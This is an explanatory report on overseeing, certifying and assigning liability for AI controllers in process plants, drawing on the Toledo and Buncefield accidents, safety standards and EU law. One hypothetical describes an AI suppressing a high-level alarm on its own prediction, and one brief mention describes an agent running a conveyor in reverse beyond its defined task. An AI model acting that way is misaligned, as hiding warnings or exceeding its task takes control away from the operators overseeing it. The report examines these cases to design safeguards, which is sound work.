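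In her short paper, she bases her argument on other people's experiments, several of them with pilots. Some of that evidence favours automation. In one set of cockpit experiments, people controlled a single loop better by hand but handled complex tasks better with an autopilot.

### Experiments in a simulated control room

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) is one of two studies that used a simulated formaldehyde plant. It recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed the results of 87. One group saw every alarm, while another had a system that filtered out the less critical ones. The filter made no clear difference to errors in the two scenarios with few alarms. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants with the filter let the reactor overheat less often and kept it under control for longer.

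A difference in errors as large as the one in the third scenario would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. But the researchers made 31 such comparisons between these two groups, so one or two would probably look significant even if the filter did nothing. The result for how long participants kept control is stronger, since a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2 times in 1,000.

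Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 people working with or without an AI that recommended control actions. Those with the AI reacted faster and reported a lower workload. They also had lower situation awareness, meaning a poorer grasp of what the plant was doing, although Abbas and colleagues claim in their abstract that it increased. The plant recovered about equally often in both groups, and the group without the AI scored better on overall performance. The analysis is exploratory, but the results fit Bainbridge's concern that decision support can weaken a person's understanding of the process.

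Participants who trusted the AI more also reacted faster, and those who departed further from its suggestions took longer to stabilise the plant. However, Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as optimal throughout, so trusting the AI was the right policy. The experiment can't show whether anyone would have caught a bad suggestion. To test that, researchers would have to insert wrong advice without warning and count how often people followed it.

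Neither study measured loss of skill, which develops over months or years. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as signs that people may fail to retake control when automation fails. Such accidents have several causes, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

### The alarm flood at Toledo

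In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than a person can deal with them. Industry guidance commonly sets the threshold at 10 alarms in 10 minutes. A single fault can trigger more than that. For example, a failed pump disturbs levels, pressures and flows in many vessels, each with its own alarms.

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers. No AI was involved. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before and around the fire, an average of one every 12 seconds (*Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery*, 2024). During the last two hours, the control room received between 24 and 281 alarms every 10 minutes.

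The refinery had been in trouble since a leak that morning. At 5:41 p.m. a control-room operator opened a valve to relieve an overfull drum. This sent naphtha, a flammable liquid, into a tower that was handling only gas. The tower overflowed into a second drum, which normally held fuel gas for the furnaces, and that drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. The alarm had a high priority and its own colour on the screen, but seven minutes passed, and 55 alarms came in, before anyone in the control room radioed the outside operators to check the drum.

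The outside operators tried to drain the drum, but naphtha was flowing into it almost twice as fast as the drain to the flare system could remove it. Two of them released some onto the ground, and the vapour ignited at 6:46. The supply valve stayed open until 7:04.

CSB concludes that less overloaded operators might have traced the naphtha to its source and closed the valve in time. One clue on their screens was the most frequent alarm of the last 75 minutes, for high flow into the fuel-gas drum, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. An operator had also temporarily hidden two high-level alarms on the overflowing tower.

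The accident supports what Bainbridge wrote about time pressure but offers little evidence about lost skill. One operator recalled that almost everything was in manual by then, so the operators were controlling the plant themselves and still could not keep up. An interlock could have stopped the flow without them. The refinery's project documents had described one that would close the supply valve when the tower was too full, but nobody installed it.

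Monthly averages hid the danger of alarm floods. A widely used American standard recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. That allows about seven hours a month, all of which could fall on one person's shift. The refinery met the standard's targets in most months of 2022. According to CSB, the refinery now measures floods daily and reviews each time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes.

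### Fewer alarms at Petromidia

The benchmark for steady running is one alarm every 10 minutes per operator, set by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an association of companies that own and run industrial plants. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery* reports that the Romanian refinery cut its alarms from more than 2 million a month to fewer than 50,000. The figure comes from Emerson, which sold the refinery its alarm-management software. Engineers used the software to find alarms that sounded repeatedly or stayed on during normal operation, then changed limits, priorities and suppression rules.

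Emerson says that cutting the refinery's alarms by over 97%, to 50,000 a month, brought it within EEMUA's recommendations. At the benchmark of one alarm every 10 minutes, an operator receives 4,320 in a 30-day month, so 50,000 would meet it only if they were spread over at least 12 operator positions. The article doesn't give the number of positions. The reduction must still have made the control room easier to work in, but we can't tell from a count taken in normal operation how bad the next alarm flood will be.

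Operators at Petromidia also no longer adjust temperatures, pressures and flows by hand. They set targets for product quality, and advanced process control recalculates the unit settings every minute. Bainbridge pointed out that frequent alarms at least give operators experience of controlling the process. Operators lose that experience in a well-automated plant with few alarms, so she expected the most successful automation to need the greatest investment in training.

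### Seven minutes on the tank

At maximum net inflow, the level in the example tank takes about 17 minutes to rise from the alarm at 4.0 m to the trip at 4.5 m. Suppose the AI also filters alarms and holds back the high-level alarm because it predicts that its own correction will lower the level. The correction fails, and the operator learns of the problem only when the level reaches 4.3 m.

| | Warning at 4.0 m | Warning at 4.3 m |
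|---|---|---|
| Time until the trip | 17 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Time the inlet valve needs to close | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Time left to notice, diagnose and decide | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |

Four minutes might be enough for an alert operator with one alarm and a practised response, but not for one who first has to work out what the AI has been doing. With a delay like the seven minutes at Toledo, the trip would act before the operator did.

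The trip should still prevent a spill, but its required reliability was calculated on the assumption that the operator's response fails only 1 time in 10. The company could hardly defend that assumption when the operator has four minutes to respond. Without credit for the operator, the trip would have to be ten times as reliable. A company can avoid this by forbidding the AI to hold back any alarm that the safety calculation relies on.

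### Warnings before the alarm

AI can also give the operator more time. Honeywell's Operations Assistant predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead in pilots and is now on sale after tests at companies including Chevron and TotalEnergies, according to Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making*. BIC Magazine reports that at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, the assistant forecast five potential events on a delayed coking unit (which cracks heavy oil residue) an average of 12 minutes before the alarms.

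These are early results from the companies involved, and neither article gives a false-alarm rate, so the published figures don't show what share of the warnings are real. Suppose a unit has five real events in 90 days and the assistant predicts all of them. If it also gives one false warning per 12-hour shift, only 1 warning in 37 is real, and operators will soon learn to ignore them. If it gives one false warning every two weeks, nearly half are real and each deserves attention.

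A false-alarm rate is hard to measure once people act on the warnings. If the operator cuts the feed and no alarm follows, the prediction may have been right, or the plant may have been fine all along. A fairer test would first run the assistant with its warnings hidden from the operators and compare its predictions with the alarms that followed.

### Approving, stopping and reviewing

An operator can approve each action before it takes effect, watch the AI and stop it if necessary, or review its decisions afterwards. Approval suits a few slow, consequential decisions, such as a new setpoint or a language-model agent's recovery plan. It is impractical for software that acts every minute, because the operator would face 480 requests in an eight-hour shift.

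Operators can start approving proposals out of habit even when the number is manageable. If one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous and the operator approves 30 per shift, a dangerous one comes up about once in 33 shifts. People did badly at a similar task in the vigilance experiments. Careful checking also adds work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer advice made performance worse because operators still worked out the decision themselves and then had to check the computer's answer too. Waiting for approval is also safe only when doing nothing is safe, and doing nothing is not safe when a tank is filling.

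A stop button lets the AI work at its own speed. In *Bots and Brains*, a consultant's presentation on AI in process safety, Craig describes a distillation column that the system runs while an operator supervises and intervenes when an alert calls for it. At the next level of automation, the operator has no part in daily running and intervenes only in failures or unforeseen situations. Bainbridge warned about this role, and Craig also lists loss of skill and over-reliance among the risks. Supervision is more realistic if the operator judges results against stated limits, with an alarm when the process crosses one, instead of trying to follow each decision.

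Review afterwards can't stop an accident in progress, but it removes the time pressure under which people do worst. An engineer comparing this month's valve positions with last year's could find a worn pump whose condition the controller had masked. But reviewers have to ask the right question. In 2019, naphtha had reached the same fuel-gas drum at Toledo by a similar route, and operators had closed the valve in time. The refinery investigated, but its corrective actions dealt with a blockage in other equipment and left the overflow route unchanged.

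Staff could oversee the same controller in three ways, by approving changes to its objective and limits, supervising its minute-by-minute control, and reviewing its behaviour every week. ENEOS's six-month review phase was a form of approval that ended once ENEOS was confident enough in the controller to let it run the valves itself.

### What the operator needs

The company has to calculate how much time operators have from the plant's physics and the slowest realistic response. If a drill shows that operators need 10 minutes to diagnose a stopped pump but have only four before the tank overfills, the company has to make the alarm sound earlier, slow the filling or automate the response. Drills should include wrong AI advice and a flood of other alarms, because operators respond faster when they expect a test of a single fault.

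Operators also need information from sources other than the AI. For the tank, a separate level reading and a display of inflow minus outflow would let them check what the AI reports. Bainbridge adds that if people must check the details of a computer's decisions, it must use a method and speed they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Few companies will slow down a controller for this reason, so most operators will have to check its results instead of the details of its decisions.

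Bainbridge suggests that operators maintain their manual skill by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or by practicing on a simulator where that is impractical. Half an hour of manual control in an eight-hour shift would give up automation's savings for about 6% of the operating time. Simulators avoid that loss and can safely include dangerous faults, but only faults that somebody has thought of. Training therefore has to cover general ways of diagnosing a problem as well as fixed responses.

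Authority to stop unsafe work helps only if people use it. Toledo's rules gave every worker the right and the responsibility to stop unsafe work, and some operators said they had done so before. That evening, the refinery coordinator ordered a shutdown only after liquid had reached the furnaces. One control-room operator had considered the situation a "normal upset". The CSB notes that stopping work often requires one person to contradict a group under stress, and it recommended guidance on when an upset has become too difficult to manage. A plant with an AI controller could set such a trigger in advance, for example by requiring staff to switch to a low feed rate after half an hour of alarm flood. The operator would then not have to justify the lost production on the spot.

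Finally, people must be able to run the plant without the AI, at least well enough to bring it to a safe state. Operators at Yokkaichi ran their column by hand for years, using more steam, so the process there still works with the controller switched off. If an optimiser keeps a plant closer to its limits than anyone could by hand, operators can't take over directly. The company then needs an automatic fallback that first moves the process to easier conditions. Bainbridge saw no useful role for the operator in failures that develop within seconds. She concluded that nobody should build a process if the consequences of such a failure are unacceptable and no reliable automatic response exists.

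## What must a company show before it switches such a system on?

Standards and laws require companies to justify their safety arrangements, whereas Bainbridge's advice on which processes to build is not binding. How much a company must show depends mostly on what the AI can affect. If the AI adjusts a steam valve on a unit with a conventional trip, few AI-specific rules apply. If the AI performs the trip itself, the company needs to meet requirements that standards committees are still writing.

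### AI as trip, as controller and as designer

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469, is the main international document on the subject. As a technical report, it informs engineers but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions.

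AI is hardest to justify as part of a safety function, such as a neural network that monitors a press by camera and stops it when it detects a hand. Functional safety standards rely on engineers writing a specification and checking the software against it, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data. ISO/IEC notes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it.

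TR 5469 therefore sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology under the existing standards. Class II technology does not meet those standards, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and find extra methods to achieve them. For class III technology, they have no adequate methods. A formula that calculates a tank's level from its measured flows could be class I, because the physics is known and anyone can inspect the formula, but a large neural network is much harder to place in that class.

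For technology that can't meet the existing standards directly, engineers set acceptance criteria for collecting the data, learning from them, and producing the output. For the press, they would have to show that the training pictures include gloved hands and poor light, that the trained network detects hands in pictures it was not trained on, and that its output arrives before the press closes.

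At Yokkaichi and Fadhili, a conventional safety trip guards a plant controlled by AI. For this arrangement, the company must show that the AI can't interfere with the trip, and that the trip is reliable enough for how often the AI's actions will require it. The trip itself can follow the ordinary standards.

TR 5469 also grades AI by its use, from A1, where it makes automatic decisions inside a safety system, to D, where it has no effect on the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) assigns level D to an AI that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to operators. A separate emergency shutdown system uses conventional logic.

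That classification is reasonable for the shutdown system, but an AI at level D can still affect safety. If the company also counts on operators to respond to a leak when it calculates risk, a wrong prediction could make them respond less well. In the invented tank example, a learned controller at level D could still make the trip necessary five times as often.

When AI helps design a safety function, any mistake it makes remains in the plant after it has finished. A language model that drafts the tank's trip logic could enter the wrong trip point, as a person could, so engineers must check its output as they would a colleague's. Checking a trip with one comparison is easy, because they can raise the simulated reading past 4.5 m and see whether the valve shuts. Checking a long start-up sequence is much more work.

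### Standards still in preparation

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is the planned successor to TR 5469 and will contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards institute DIN, describes part 1 as covering the same three uses, alongside the ordinary functional safety standards. Part 3 gives examples, and ISO/IEC took comments on a committee draft of it until 11 April 2026. No part appears to have been published yet.

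ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (September 2025) schedules the draft ballots within 12 months and publication within 36 months, or by September 2028. The committee may later turn the specification into a full international standard.

The general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, is also due for replacement, though its second edition, from 2010, is still current. IEC (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on part 1 of the third edition, and IEC gives the same date for part 3, which covers software. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

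Under the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the new IEC 61508 would apply to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with TS 22440. For class III, a company could claim a SIL for the computer that runs the software, but the draft provides no way to claim one for the software itself. The final wording may differ.

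If both projects stay on schedule, the new IEC 61508 could appear more than a year before the specification it relies on for class II. During that time, a company will have to negotiate its own evidence with an assessor unless it keeps AI out of the trip.

### Machines sold in the European Union

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. A correction changed this from the originally published date of 14 January. The regulation binds manufacturers, including a company that builds a machine for its own use.

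Manufacturers can certify many machines themselves, but under Annex I of the regulation, an independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If a machine has such a system built in, the notified body must assess that system but not the rest of the machine. The camera network on the press would probably need this assessment, but a learned controller that only sets the speed of a conveyor would not, because it performs no safety function.

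The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a system that continues to learn in use, but it is less certain whether it covers a network that stops learning before sale. The broader reading is safer, because a manufacturer that wrongly assumes such a network is excluded will have sold a machine without a required assessment.

Annex III prohibits self-evolving control systems that work with varying degrees of autonomy from making a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, whether or not they perform a safety function. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

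For a mobile robot, the movement space could be a marked area of the factory floor, which a separate scanner or fence enforces. The task is harder to define. In the Stuttgart experiments, a language-model agent ran a stuck conveyor backwards for two seconds. If the manufacturer had defined the task as carrying parts forward, the agent would have gone beyond it. The manufacturer could block reverse motion in the PLC, and it is easier to show that this block works than to show that a language model will never command reverse motion.

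The regulation rarely covers a whole process plant, because tanks and distillation columns are not machines. It applies to items such as pumps, compressors and packaging lines.

### Which plants the AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. Those requirements include risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. An industrial AI system can be classified as high-risk in two ways.

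Annex III of the Act lists safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI that protects a district heating network or a waterworks from excessive pressure could therefore be high-risk. Refineries, chemical works and car factories are not on this list.

A system in those plants can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws and those laws require a third party to assess the product. Pressure equipment is one example, so a learned device that protects a reactor from overpressure could qualify. A controller like the one at Yokkaichi, which adjusts two valves within conventional safeguards, probably would not.

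The Act defines a safety component broadly, as one that performs a safety function or one whose failure endangers people or property. A controller that can overfill a tank might meet the second part of that definition even if nobody installed it for safety. The product would still have to require third-party assessment, which excludes many controllers.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law from July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

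In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and the Council also agreed to exempt machinery from direct application of the Act's high-risk requirements and to let the Commission add requirements for AI in machinery under the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers should then have one set of rules instead of two. The Machinery Regulation's provisions on self-evolving systems do not depend on these additions.

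An AI at a small heating company may face stricter AI rules than one at a refinery, where an accident could kill many people. But refineries are already subject to laws on major accidents, which apply whatever kind of controller the plant uses.

### Plants that can cause a major accident

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, covers sites that hold hazardous chemicals above set quantities. The threshold for flammable liquids is 10,000 pounds, or about 4.5 tonnes. The invented tank holds 30 m³ at its normal level, roughly 24 tonnes, but it might still be exempt because the rule excludes flammable liquids stored in unpressurised tanks and kept below their boiling point without refrigeration.

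A plant under the rule must carry out a process hazard analysis, and HAZOP is one of the accepted methods. The team must include someone with experience of that process. The analysis must consider earlier incidents, human factors and what happens if the controls, including an AI controller, fail. The company must update it at least every five years. The rule also accepts an "appropriate equivalent methodology", so a company could argue for adding STPA to find dangerous commands from a controller that is working as designed.

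The company must follow a written procedure, called management of change, before it changes chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures. This procedure must cover the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The company must train staff whose work is affected before the changed process starts. If the change is large enough to alter the plant's safety information, the company must also carry out a safety review before start-up.

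The EU's equivalent is Directive 2012/18/EU, called Seveso III after a 1976 accident in Italy. Its thresholds apply to the whole site and are much higher, at 5,000 tonnes for most ordinary flammable liquids and 2,500 tonnes for petroleum products such as petrol. The invented tank alone holds far less than this, but a depot with one full 10,000 m³ petrol tank, the size in HSE's worked example, would hold about 7,500 tonnes.

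Seveso III requires the operating company to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, and to be able to prove this to the authorities at any time. Companies whose sites hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances must submit a safety report. If a modification could significantly affect major-accident hazards, the company must review its safety documents and inform the authority before making the change.

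Neither law mentions machine learning, but both are useful for AI because they make the company responsible for understanding its own hazards, whatever technology it uses. Their weakness is that a company can miss a hazard because nobody recognised that a software update counts as a change.

### Does retraining count as a change?

The American rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the original design specification. A new valve of the same type and rating qualifies. A retrained policy is much harder to exempt, because no specification fully describes how the old policy behaved.

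Retraining that changes a controller's commands should go through management of change. This is an interpretation of the rule, but the alternative would let a company replace the decision-making part of its control system without asking what could go wrong.

| What changes | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|
| An operator moves a setpoint within its approved range. | Ordinary operation, with no change review. |
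| Engineers retrain the policy on newer data. | A change review, with every earlier test repeated on the new version. |
| A supplier replaces the language model behind an agent. | A change review, even if nothing on site has changed. |
| The plant receives a new feedstock and the policy stays the same. | The review of the feedstock must also test the policy. |
| The policy continues to learn while it controls the plant. | Not acceptable without fixed limits that make every possible policy safe. |

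According to ISO/IEC, continued learning undermines verification because each update moves the function further from the behaviour that engineers tested. More data can also make a model worse in rare conditions, because most of the examples come from ordinary operation. A controller that updates itself every minute would produce 1,440 new versions a day, more than any company can review.

Under the EU's AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not require a new assessment if the provider specified them at the first one. The EU's Machinery Regulation likewise excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned from its definition of a "substantial modification". A plant could apply the same principle by approving a retraining method, a fixed set of tests and firm limits on the valve, and then using a shorter review for each version that passes.

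That review would still have to compare the versions case by case. According to IEC, the forthcoming software part of IEC 61508 adds requirements for regression testing, which checks that a modification has not broken something that worked before. These requirements are for safety software, but they are also a sensible model for a learned controller.

### The guidance from nine agencies

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies issued guidance on AI in industrial control systems. According to its disclaimer, following the guidance is voluntary.

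Its first principle is to understand AI, including the ways it can fail and the skills that staff may lose by relying on it. Staff should learn to check an AI's output by other means, such as another sensor or their own senses.

The second is to consider whether AI suits the task. A company should find out whether an established technology would do the job before choosing a more complex one. This test would be useful for a learned level controller on the invented tank, since a PID loop can already hold the level.

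Under the third principle, governance and assurance, the company assigns responsibilities to managers, engineers, security staff and suppliers. It then tests the AI in stages, first with simple tests away from the plant and then on realistic equipment, before any trial in production. CISA acknowledges that current AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI systems may not meet industrial plants' safety standards.

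The fourth is to build in oversight and failsafes. Companies should keep an inventory of AI components, record their inputs and outputs, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control. They should also update their existing emergency procedures to cover failures of the AI.

The agencies advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Read strictly, this advice discourages the closed-loop operation at Yokkaichi, where nobody approves individual valve movements. The document's main worked example is an easier case, an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. A bad prediction could waste a spare part or miss a fault, but it would not open a valve. The guidance is therefore more useful as a checklist for introducing AI than for proving that a particular controller is safe.

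### A safety case for the tank

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Suppose the company wants a learned controller to operate the hypothetical tank's inlet valve. The main claim in its safety case is that overfilling will cause a fire no more than once in 100,000 years.

The company has no record of the AI controller running this tank, so it can't justify claiming a low failure rate. It can design the safety case to need only a modest claim. It adds the mechanical float valve at 4.3 m, gives the alarm its own sensor and tests the trip every three months. It also requires staff to return to the PID loop after the AI controller's first dangerous failure and leave the AI off for at least a year. The AI can then cause no more than one such failure in any year, provided staff notice it.

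| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI causes at most one dangerous failure a year. | Staff switch it off for a year after the first. | Simulated faults, an advisory trial and a written shutdown rule | Someone corrects a failure and doesn't report it. |
| The operator stops the filling 9 times in 10. | The alarm has its own sensor, and the AI can't suppress it. | Timed drills with wrong AI advice and other alarms | An alarm flood hides the warning. |
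| The float valve works 9 times in 10. | It uses none of the controller's sensors, wiring or software. | Inspections and tests with a raised float | Dirt or corrosion jams it. |
| The trip fails at most 1 time in 400. | It has its own sensor and valve, with a test every three months. | Failure data for its parts and test records | A technician leaves it switched off. |
| The controller in service is the version that the company assessed. | Every new version needs a change review. | Version records and tests of access permissions | A supplier's update bypasses the review. |

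With one controller failure a year, and ignition in 0.3 of spills, the expected frequency of fires is

1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/400 × 0.3 = 0.0000075 a year

or about once in 130,000 years. If the company returns to the PID loop partway through the year, that loop's usual 0.1 failures a year raise the total to at most 0.00000825, still within the target. The safety filter receives no credit, because it relies on the controller's level sensor.

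The case covers only overfilling. The company needs separate arguments for an inlet that stays closed too long, which could run the outlet pump dry and fill the vessel upstream. It also has to show that the safeguards are independent, for example by checking that the float valve and the trip don't both depend on a pipe that could block.

The most serious weakness in the table may be that technicians can leave the trip switched off after a test, which has nothing to do with AI. If they do so after 1 test in 100, the trip's probability of failure rises from 1 in 400 to 1 in 80. Fires would then occur about once in 27,000 years, nearly four times as often as the company tolerates. A second person who catches nine out of ten of these mistakes would reduce the frequency to about once in 95,000 years, just short of the target. Adding monthly tests to this check would reduce it to about once in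 180,000 years.

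## Who is accountable when the system causes harm?

The safety case for the invented tank still allows a fire about once in 130,000 years. If one happens, somebody must explain it, somebody must pay, a court may punish somebody, and people will want to know who is to blame. These can be four different people or organizations. For example, an insurer pays without having done anything wrong, and a court can fine a company for a failure that many employees each played a small part in.

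Failing to explain an accident can bring its own penalties. NSPE's *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an article from the American society for licensed engineers, gives an example from outside industry. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi dragged an injured pedestrian more than 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Cruise left the dragging out of its mandatory crash report, which led to a criminal charge and a $500,000 fine.

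If a plant with a learned controller causes harm, at least seven parties could face questions about their responsibility. They include the operating company, which holds the plant's legal duties; the control-room operator; the maker of the instruments and valves; the supplier that trained the controller; and the integrator that connected the controller to the equipment. A certifier may also have assessed the safety equipment, and an engineer may have signed the design. No court seems to have divided fault among such parties for a process-plant accident caused by a learned controller. The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot involved no AI, but the courts examined in detail the roles of most of these parties, in their conventional form.

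### The night at Buncefield

Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture between the oil companies Total and Chevron, owned part of the depot, and Total's employees ran it. At about 6:50 p.m. on 10 December 2005, they began to fill Tank 912 with petrol. The consignment was 8,400 m³, but the tank had room for only 4,971 m³ below its high alarm, so somebody had to switch the flow to another tank during the night.

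According to the High Court's civil judgment in *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (2009), the tank's gauge stuck at 12.19 m soon after 3 a.m. The petrol passed the high alarm level at about 3:29 and a second alarm level at about 3:34, but neither alarm sounded because both depended on the gauge. An independent switch at 13.11 m should then have closed the inlet valves but did not. At the same rate of filling, the petrol would have reached the switch at about 3:55, almost an hour and a half before the tank overflowed.

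The court estimated that petrol began to spill from the roof vents at about 5:20. The Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, reporting for the two regulators that investigated, says the tank was overflowing by 5:37. This difference may explain why the court puts the spill at 300 tonnes, or roughly 400,000 litres, and the regulators at over 250,000 litres. Each figure is consistent with the recorded flow rates, given its starting time.

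At 5:50 a tanker driver reported a strong smell of petrol and a white mist. Three minutes later, a distant control centre raised the pipeline's flow from about 550 to 900 m³ an hour without telling the depot. One of the two supervisors in the control room went outside and radioed that a tank seemed to have split. The other tried to divert the flow but thought a different pipeline was filling Tank 912, so he diverted the wrong pipeline. At 6:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour.

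The explosion injured 43 people. Nobody died, largely because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was almost empty. The fire burned for five days and spread to more than 20 tanks. Fuel and firefighting foam leaked through the walls around the tanks and into the chalk below, which supplies drinking water.

### A gauge that stuck and a missing padlock

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called Motherwell Control Systems, the maintenance contractor, which never found the cause. Nobody entered the failures in the defect log, and the depot's operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed.

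The independent switch had a test lever that was horizontal in normal use. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and lowering it disabled the switch on any tank where the switch guarded against overfilling. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but TAV Engineering, which designed the switch, did not make this clear. Motherwell's staff apparently took the padlock for protection against tampering and installed the switch without it. The depot's staff had the switch tested periodically, unaware that the lever needed locking afterwards.

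The lever's lowered position was for testing switches that detect a low level, so it had no use on Tank 912. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal.

The control room had other weaknesses. Its one gauge screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and Tank 912's window was at or near the back of a stack of windows. An emergency stop button on the screen had never been connected to anything. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre adds that the system could warn when a tank's level did not move as expected, but that staff had not set this up correctly for Tank 912.

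Total had received a clear warning. In August 2003 another tank's gauge stuck, and the level rose by about 4 m before the independent switch closed the inlet. The depot reported this to head office, which did not respond. Supervisors were also under pressure. The depot handled four times as much fuel as in its early days, and supervisors sometimes worked 84 hours in seven days, including overtime.

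### Fines for five companies

The criminal case ended in July 2010. All five defendants were companies.

| Company | Role | Plea or verdict | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total UK | Ran the HOSL site from day to day | Pleaded guilty | £3.6 million |
| HOSL | Held the legal duty to prevent major accidents at its site | Guilty at trial of failing in that duty; admitted pollution | £1.45 million |
| British Pipeline Agency | Ran the neighbouring site, where a containment wall leaked | Pleaded guilty | £300,000 |
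| Motherwell Control Systems | Installed the switch and maintained the gauge | Guilty at trial | £1,000 |
| TAV Engineering | Designed and supplied the switch | Guilty at trial | £1,000 |

These figures come from SHP Online's *£5.3m fine for Buncefield devastation*. The official report gives Total's fine as £2.6 million, which is probably a mistake, because HSE's *Buncefield response* says the five companies had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. The sum is £9.4 million if Total's fine was £3.6 million, but only £8.4 million with the lower figure.

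The fines are a poor guide to blame. TAV and Motherwell both contributed to disabling the last safeguard against an overflow, but by 2010 TAV was dormant and Motherwell was in liquidation. A small company that supplies an AI controller could also stop trading before a case reaches court.

HOSL's conviction is relevant to any company that has someone else run an AI system, because HOSL kept its legal duty even though it had delegated the work. The company had a board but no employees. The board met twice a year and never scrutinised the safety report that a contractor had written for it.

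### Who paid for the damage

The damages claims came to more than £750 million, about 140 times the fines. Total and HOSL admitted that one of them was liable for the supervisor's negligence, as an employer normally is for its staff. Total argued that the joint-venture contracts made HOSL responsible. The judge looked at who had actually controlled the supervisor's work and decided that it was Total.

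The judge also found Total's head office at fault. Nobody had written instructions for filling tanks, although Total's own safety system called for a risk analysis that would have led to them. More than 20% of the time, staff had filled a tank until an alarm went off. He considered it unjust for the supervisor alone to bear the blame.

Total then tried to recover money from Chevron and HOSL under indemnity clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. The judge ruled that the clauses did not cover losses caused by Total's own negligence. The law firm Weightmans reports that the Court of Appeal also refused Total an indemnity. TAV settled with Total during the trial, and Motherwell took no part in it.

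If a learned controller had been filling the tank, the claimants would have had to show that the people who chose, tested or supervised it were negligent, because software is not an employee. But Total and HOSL also admitted that one of them was liable under the English rule from *Rylands v Fletcher*, which can make a company liable for damage caused when something dangerous escapes from its land, even if nobody was negligent. That rule would apply equally if an AI had filled the tank.

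### Robert Williams and the robot's maker

Robert Williams, 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where a robotic system fetched parts from high storage racks. On 25 January 1979 the system was running slowly. According to Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot*, he reportedly climbed into the racks to get parts by hand, and a one-ton robot's arm struck his head and killed him.

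According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, his family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury ordered the robot's manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay the family $10 million.

Ford ran the plant, but the robot's maker had to pay, probably because of state workers' compensation laws. Under these laws, employers or their insurers pay for injuries at work without anyone having to prove fault. In return, workers and their families generally cannot sue the employer, except in special cases such as deliberate harm. They can still sue the company that made the machine, so American lawsuits over injuries at work tend to target the equipment maker, even if the employer's decisions contributed more to the accident.

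People outside the company can sue it for negligence. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it fell short of reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. Installing an untested update or ignoring a gauge that keeps sticking could be negligent.

Product liability, also mostly state law in the United States, covers manufacturing faults, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. To judge a design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. The pin that TAV added to its lever would be a good example of such an alternative. For a learned controller, the alternative might be a safety filter or training that included a stopped pump. Courts have not settled when software alone counts as a product, although a machine containing software clearly does.

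### The European rules from December 2026

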